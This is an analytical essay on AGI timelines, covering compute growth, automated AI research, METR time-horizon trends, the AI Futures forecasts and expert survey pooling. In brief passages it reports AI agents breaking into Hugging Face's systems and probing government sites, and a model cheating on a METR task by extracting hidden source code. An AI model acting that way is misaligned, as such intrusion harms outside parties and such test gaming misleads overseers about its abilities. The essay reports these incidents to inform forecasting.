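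The example forecast doesn't fit this pattern. It gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, which implies a 2.3% chance for each tenfold increase before then. If that figure stayed the same, the slowdown would put the median in 2086. To keep the median in 2046, each tenfold increase after 2030 must carry about an 8% chance, more than three times the earlier figure. This is reasonable if the last steps matter most, but it means the yearly chance rises after 2030 despite the slowdown. Someone who expects the yearly chance to drop sharply around 2030, and still has a median in the 2040s, should give AGI well over a 10% chance by 2030.

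Ord suggests another reason to expect less progress in each later year. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a halving takes about nine years, but at 1.4-fold a year it takes about 41. Small reductions in error have brought large gains in useful skills, though, so we can infer little from this about how many halvings AGI needs.

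Erdil also estimates the computing power needed to run AI workers. He expects AI systems to be no more efficient than the brain at first, so they would need roughly as much computing power as the human workforce to replace it. He estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, so all human brains together perform about 10^25. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's chips in data centres could perform about 4 × 10^21. If chip prices keep falling and the world spends $10 trillion a year, data centres would reach 10^26 in about 20 years, ten times the total for all human brains. But if capacity kept tripling each year, it would match all human brains by about the end of 2031. The 20-year figure therefore depends on the same slowdown and adds little independent support for a late date.

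The strongest evidence against Erdil's estimate concerns cost. He expected AI to lose its price advantage as it took on longer and more complicated work. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI has continued to cost around 3% as much as humans on METR's software tasks, even as the tasks have become much longer. Erdil also noted that revenue per chip hadn't grown since ChatGPT appeared, and wouldn't have been surprised to see it fall. It seems to have risen instead. In the first half of 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700%, far faster than the supply of chips, and the price of renting a 2022 chip rose by half after December 2025.

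That revenue could pay for continued growth beyond 2030, but only if AI companies can turn money into chips quickly enough. New chip factories take years to build, and production diverted from phones and laptops cannot be diverted again. Some slowing in the early 2030s therefore seems more likely than not. The median date depends on how severe the slowing is, which is much less clear.

### AI systems as AI researchers

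The most important objection to a median in the 2040s is that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers might find better algorithms so quickly that the slowdown in chips would hardly matter. In September 2026, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 19 others argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this possibility should be taken seriously. The others include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who know their companies' research from the inside but also have a stake in how the public regards it.

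Their main argument concerns the returns to research effort, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. After full automation, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce more than doubles efficiency, so the next round goes faster. If r is below 1, each round goes more slowly and progress fades. Chan and his co-authors cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

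Erdil's main objection is that researchers need ideas and also chips to run experiments. He thinks a vast number of AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon run short of experiments to learn from. He adds that many important algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so researchers can't find or use them without ever larger training runs. He also doubts that a researcher's job is much easier to automate than other remote work.

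Chan and his co-authors concede much of this. The limited evidence suggests that software progress alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve these predictions. Training runs can also take three months or more, which would set a minimum time for each generation unless developers found ways to improve a model without retraining it.

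Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask how much each extra point must raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The loop has three links, and progress accelerates when their product is greater than 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms

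They estimate the first link by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The third link is about 6.5. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%.

To estimate the gain so far, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models released more than a year apart, whose scores differ by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% a point, below the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

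Their conclusion is sensitive to both numbers. They cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else is unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7% a point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only about 4% a point, which is too low on either estimate of algorithmic progress. The data are too weak to show with any confidence whether the loop is already sustaining itself.

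Even if a loop of AI improving AI starts, it may stop quickly. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve limits it. They think AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as with making code run faster, and least where it takes many, as with designing new kinds of network.

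By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research and development that AI completes under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The evidence that its models are improving faster is less dramatic. Wiblin says that when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, the company's internal version of the capabilities index rose by six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months progress returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from training an unusually large model. Two readings two months apart can't show whether AI help is speeding up progress, and a steady pace might depend on that help if the remaining problems are getting harder.

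Research judgement is harder to assess than code. As evidence for acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Mythos chose better research directions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time. Wiblin explains that the company had selected cases in which the researcher had gone wrong. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20% of the time. Other AI models did the judging. The 64% result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos could direct research by itself.

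Ord considers it an error to treat AI research as mere programming, or as hill-climbing, in which researchers keep making small changes and retain whatever works. He thinks growth could be explosive if hill-climbing is enough. But the field has also relied on rare conceptual advances, and he thinks current systems haven't shown that they can produce them. Without that ability, AI could speed up routine work enormously while researchers still waited for the next idea. A researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, mostly because of shared software. Yet the time saved has done little more than keep the field moving at a steady pace.

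Erdil calls his own arguments against a software explosion "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Clark is much more confident that AI will be able to do the research. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Even if he is right, the effect on progress could be small, since Wiblin thinks replacing all of Anthropic's staff might speed up its research twofold or twentyfold.

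This is the weakest of the four premises. Experiments will probably limit automated research, but there is a substantial chance that they won't, and in that case AGI could come within a few years.

### Wars, busts and deliberate slowing

Most extrapolations give the date when AGI could arrive if nothing goes wrong. Ord considers it an error to forecast what could happen instead of what will. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could set back the supply of computing power by years. Samotsvety allowed only modestly for this risk in its 2030 forecast, but most of the effect would come in later decades, because a war is more likely to have happened by then.

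AI investment could also collapse without a war. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so spending could fall quickly if investors lost confidence. Wiblin estimates that data centres built at the 2026 rate must eventually earn about $600 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for a little over $200 billion by the end of 2026. Their revenue is growing quickly enough to close the gap, but if growth slowed as it did for internet revenue after 2000, investors would have paid for far more chips than customers needed. Researchers could still rent those chips cheaply, so a bust would slow the growth of computing power without reversing it.

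Companies have begun to slow AI development deliberately, which was previously only a proposal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks that August, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), and said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

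These pauses are weak evidence for a delay of decades. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and rival companies kept working. The pauses do show that a leading company will stop valuable work after an accident, which many people had doubted. Larger accidents might lead to longer stops. Wiblin reports that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have called for an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of AI. Ord would go further and support a moratorium on superintelligence that lasts until society decides to lift it. He points out that nobody has to police most laboratories to prevent human cloning, because most researchers don't want to clone people. He also thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters.

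Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, cancelled projects came to $85 billion, which is small beside the $600 billion that the industry may invest in 2026 alone.

The risk of an interruption moves the median only slightly. In the simple model with a slowdown in 2030, adding a 30% chance that all progress stops for five years from then moves the median from late 2044 to mid-2046, because in most cases the halt never happens. Interruptions matter more for the late tail, particularly if a moratorium could last for generations or a catastrophe could end AI research.

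### Which premises a 2040s median needs

A forecaster can abandon the fourth premise and still have a median in the 2040s, since the model reaches 2044 even without interruptions. The first premise is harder to abandon, because if AI that performs well on today's tests could already do almost any job, only a few tenfold increases could remain, and AGI would probably arrive before a slowdown in chips made much difference.

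The argument for decades depends on both the slowdown in computing power and the limit on automated research. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, the model's median date for AGI falls to 2035, even if automated researchers don't speed up progress. If growth in computing power slows but automated researchers can make up for it with better algorithms, the slowdown no longer delays AGI much.

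The model also shows how much doubt about the third premise is compatible with a 2040s median. If automated research has a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2032 (Erdil's probability for a software explosion), and the slower curve applies otherwise, the median moves from late 2044 to early 2041. At 20%, it moves to 2036. A forecaster who gives each tenfold increase a 6% chance can therefore put only about 13% on a fast feedback loop and keep the median in the 2040s.

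A forecaster who thinks more progress is needed to reach AGI can hold a median in the 2040s without claiming to know that automated research will fail. If each tenfold increase has only a 4% chance of producing AGI, the slower curve alone gives a median of 2057. Adding a 20% chance of a fast feedback loop moves the median to 2045 and gives a 36% chance of AGI by 2032.

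## What measured trends say about arrival by the early 2030s

The strongest evidence against a median in the 2040s comes from measurements of what AI systems can do. Scores have risen so quickly that simply extending the trend gives dates around 2030 or earlier. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

### How METR measures time horizons

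*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and times how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A model's results vary a good deal between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results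 on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

All rows but the last come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January 2026 on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures for the newer models are somewhat lower than those shown here.

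The speed of the trend depends on the start date and the tasks used. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is a reasonable summary of the recent pace.

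Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated that pace. She published her forecasts for 2026 in January, when the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

METR has since had trouble measuring the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those, so the times for the rest are estimates. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) also detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how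 METR scores cheating attempts.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results from a harder set of tasks that would take people far longer (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially.

### From 16 hours to a year of work

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. Counting from spring 2026, AI would have even odds of completing a year-long software project by mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, or by spring 2030 if each takes seven.

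Even odds are too low for most jobs. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). That puts the 80% standard two doublings behind. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. If the curve passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at four hours, the odds of success are:

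odds = 16 ÷ task length in hours

The odds of success on a four-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. Odds of 99 to 1 require a task of about ten minutes, so a 99% standard is between six and seven doublings behind a 50% standard.

| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 |
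| 7 months | Spring 2030 | Mid-2031 | Early 2034 |

The last column is very rough. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 99% success rate is also an unfair standard for a year-long project, since people often fail at those too.

Requiring AI to complete tasks that take ten years of work instead of one adds 3.3 doublings, which delays the projected date by 13 months at the faster rate and less than two years at the slower one. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s therefore has to argue that the trend will slow down or that task length is the wrong measure.

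### Other fields and messier work

METR's tasks are nearly all software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in software, it is ten doublings behind. Those doublings would take 3.3 years at four months each, or 5.8 years at seven. Because AGI has to cover such fields too, this lag alone would move the date under the 50% standard to late 2031 or early 2036.

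That calculation assumes that the weaker fields improve as quickly as software. This assumption is least certain for work that depends on judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A new test of professional work shows how much results depend on the choice of tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested agents on long assignments in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 8.5%, although graders had overwhelmingly preferred its predecessor's work to that of professionals on the shorter assignments in GDPval.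 Safety filters lowered some GDPx scores, and the test's designers meant it to be hard for the best models. A low score in its first month is therefore weak evidence that AI will take long to master it.

Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and the people METR times are new to the problem. Naam notes that an expert who knew the field might be up to ten times faster. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks score it.

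OpenAI and Google have published figures on AI performance on real tasks inside their companies. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

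A fixed gap of 33 times is only five doublings, so by itself it would delay AGI by less than two years at the recent pace. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Getting from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings, and the date depends almost entirely on how long each one takes:

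- At four months each, AI reaches 2,000 hours in early 2031.
- At seven months, it gets there in spring 2034.
- At a year, it gets there in 2039.
- At 18 months, it gets there in early 2046.

A forecaster who trusts these figures and keeps a median of 2046 must therefore expect progress on real work to be four or five times slower than on METR's tests. A few months of data aren't enough to tell whether it will be, and researchers may also hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But these figures are still the best evidence for a later date, because they concern the work AI would have to automate before it could speed up its own development.

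### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a second trend, which continues after models master any single test. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, roughly the recent rate, the horizon would double every four months. Because METR's measurements have a ceiling, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal version of the index instead, and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

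The agreement between the two trends is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already tested. Both trends also use tasks with clear answers, so both could fail to reflect the same weakness.

Neither ECI scores nor time horizons have a level that marks AGI. An ECI score ranks a model against other models, and no score means "as good as people at all cognitive work". Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, but nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace even a programmer, and perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. The two trends therefore give a fair idea of how fast AI is progressing, but they are a poor guide to how far away AGI is.

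### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported evidence that progress had sped up. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they saw internal data and scores for three models more capable than any available to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before and about 29 since. By the rule of thumb, the time horizon would now double every two months.

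Wiblin described earlier evidence that Anthropic's progress had returned to its old rate after one large jump. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Allowing for other doubts, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

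METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. As Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it has lasted. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli suggests that another likely cause is that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up.

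People outside Anthropic can't tell which of these explanations is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

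Self-reported productivity is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. Staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the index was rising only about twice as fast. They may be overestimating, or coding and writing faster may not speed up the slowest parts of research.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project turns trends like these into dates. Its model projects the growth of effective compute and estimates how much AI needs to reach each of three main milestones:

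- **Automated coder.** The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** The company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best in the world.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

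AI assistance speeds up research as effective compute grows, so each milestone makes the next one arrive sooner. Only the last milestone is close to AGI as most forecasters define it.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift because it is easier to say how much uplift would amount to full automation. A simple version of the calculation uses Kokotajlo's central estimates:

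1. AI makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
2. An automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.
3. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The starting point is disputed. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, while a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this range is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true speed-up were 1.2 times and each doubling took ten months, the same calculation would give early 2032.

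The three forecasters used all three methods and their own judgement to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. Their median dates were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their 90% dates were much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

METR's findings at Anthropic changed the forecasts within three months. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate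 all white-collar work before 2028.

| What they extrapolate | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gain from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

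These five dates rely on much of the same evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. Anthropic supplied the staff surveys, the automation ratings and the scores behind METR's estimate. If the company's tests overstate progress, most of the dates are too early. The full model's date also comes from keeping only the runs that matched an event that had been very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, which moved the predictions later, but they were still unsure which part of the model had been wrong.

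### Objections to dates before 2030

The AI companies' own dates are similar. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the same year as Clark's forecast of AI that can build its own successor.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had been more cautious about how much AI was helping. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited his private estimate that AI made research staff 1.7 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain in coding that Anthropic's employees reported. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, which suggests that he was sceptical of the companies' surveys and still underestimated their progress.

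Tadepalli's main objection is harder to answer. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings but has since become less comfortable doing so. He also points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI in the 2040s often grant that AI may soon do that research, but doubt that it will quickly master everything else, because data about other work is slow to collect. METR didn't test that step. The AI Futures model treats it as one more research milestone, so its dates for white-collar work rest on an assumption that early and late forecasters dispute.

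Some people who take very early dates seriously also think the November forecasts went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### The chance by 2030 and by 2035

For AGI to arrive by the start of 2030, AI would probably have to automate AI research by about the end of 2028, then master other cognitive work within a year or so, without a long halt. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives an estimate that depends heavily on disputed judgements. The table's threshold for AGI is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's, which excludes physical work.

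| View | AI research automated by end of 2028 | Other cognitive work follows by 2030 | No long halt | AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts real-work data most | 15% | 40% | 85% | 5% |
| Gives weight to both | 40% | 50% | 85% | 17% |
| Close to AI Futures | 85% | 80% | 85% | 58% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. Its 40% is lower than Mowshowitz's comments suggest, because OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work are hard to reconcile with fully automated research within about two years. Its 50% reflects how little evidence there is about the step Tadepalli questions.

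Slower progress along the same path could still lead to AGI by 2035. Even if the real-work horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach a year of work by 2034. With a 65% chance that AI automates its own research by the end of 2033, a 70% chance that the rest of what AGI requires follows by 2035, and an 80% chance of no long halt, the chance of AGI by the start of 2035 is about 36%, compared with 26% in the example forecast.

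The example forecaster's 10% chance by 2030 was defensible when chosen in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. By November it was too low for AGI limited to cognitive work, and between 15% and 20% fits the evidence better. It is still defensible for HLMI, which includes manual tasks that METR's software tests and the AI Futures milestones don't cover.

A forecaster can raise the early probabilities and still have a median in the 2040s. If the chance of AGI is 36% by 2035 and growth in computing power has slowed by then, the 2.7% yearly chance from the earlier slowdown model would put the median in late 2043. To keep the median at 2046, the forecaster would need a yearly chance of about 2.2% after 2035.

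## What expert surveys report and how pooling widens the range

Surveys of AI researchers are the best-known source of AGI dates in the 2040s. For more than a decade they have given even odds of AGI by around mid-century, while trends in AI capabilities mostly point to the early 2030s. The surveys' medians depend heavily on how the question is worded, and much of their range comes from combining the forecasts of people who disagree.

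### Survey dates since 2012

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI experts about their easier version of HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050, and the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. AI Impacts has since run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks nearly the same questions each time, about its own, stricter version of HLMI and about the full automation of labor (FAOL).

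| Date of answers | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Wait for HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates up to 2023 from Grace and colleagues, and the latest dates from Portfolio. Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey because Grace and colleagues first published that figure, then changed it by a year after improving their code and data cleaning.

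The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then moved 18 years earlier in little more than two. Forecasts of specific abilities changed much less. For 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, a 13-year change in the date when machines can do every task looks large compared with a one-year change for concrete tasks.

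### How wording changes the date

Respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023, and 56 years after it in 2024. Although the gap narrowed, the wait for FAOL has been about four times the wait for HLMI in each of the last three surveys. If respondents thought FAOL needed a fixed amount of extra work after HLMI, the gap should have stayed the same as HLMI came closer. The steady ratio suggests that people judge the same distance differently depending on which question they are asked.

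Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would help explain the gap, but the question was only about feasibility. When asked for an occupation that machines would take over late, FAOL respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. AI has since advanced fastest in those fields, so thinking about particular jobs did not obviously improve these forecasts.

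The survey has another wording effect. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. The other half gave the chance of arrival within a fixed number of years. The median answers in 2023 were far apart:

| Threshold | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
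| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Grace and colleagues fitted probability curves to the survey answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The curves reached a 50% chance in 2040, 17 years away, for people who had named years, and in 2057, 34 years away, for people who had named probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally, because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

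The same thing happens with an ordinary job. Among people who estimated the chance that machines could replace shop assistants by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when others were asked to name the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose a year before 2043.

FAOL answers have moved less than the headline dates suggest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023 the answers were 40, 70 and 100 years. Because the surveys were seven years apart, the 10% date moved only from 2066 to 2063, while the 90% date moved from 2216 to 2123. Respondents had become much more confident that full automation would eventually arrive, but hardly more likely to expect it soon.

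A less demanding definition of AGI can make the forecast date decades earlier. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers thought AGI already existed. Playtech reports that another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI around 2030. Each person chose one period, so the poll measures disagreement between respondents but not how sure each one was.

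### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts turns each respondent's three answers into a curve, then combines the curves.

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of waiting-time curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Two numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three. The simplest gamma curve has a constant hazard rate, and if it gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years, the chance within t years is:

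1 − 2^(−t/20)

The curve gives a probability of 13% within four years and 97% within 100. The example forecaster gave 10% and 90%, so the curve lowers the probability after 2126 from 10% to 3%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found worse cases. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The fitting method minimises squared errors in probability, so it treats a miss from 90% to nearly 100% like a miss from 50% to 60%, although the first almost eliminates the chance of a longer wait. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

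The choice of how to combine the curves matters much more. There are three common methods:

- **Averaging probabilities.** For each year, add everyone's chance of arrival by then and divide by the number of people. AI Impacts uses this method.
- **Taking medians.** For each year, use the middle person's probability. Taking the middle date for each probability gives the same curve.
- **Taking the geometric mean of odds.** Convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply the odds of all n people together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability.

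Suppose three experts make lognormal forecasts at the start of 2026, each with a fairly narrow range. Rounded to the nearest year, the methods give:

| Forecast | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 2029 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Middle expert | 2037 | 2046 | 2063 |
| Late expert | 2062 | 2093 | 2150 |
| Average of probabilities | 2031 | 2046 | 2112 |
| Median | 2037 | 2046 | 2063 |
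| Geometric mean of odds | 2039 | 2046 | 2057 |

All three methods give even odds of AGI by 2046, but the 80% interval spans 81 years with averaging, 26 with medians and 18 with the geometric mean. Without the middle expert, averaging the other two forecasts gives 2030, 2046 and 2126, the same dates as the example forecast. Yet each of those two experts sees less than a 4% chance that AGI arrives in the 2040s.

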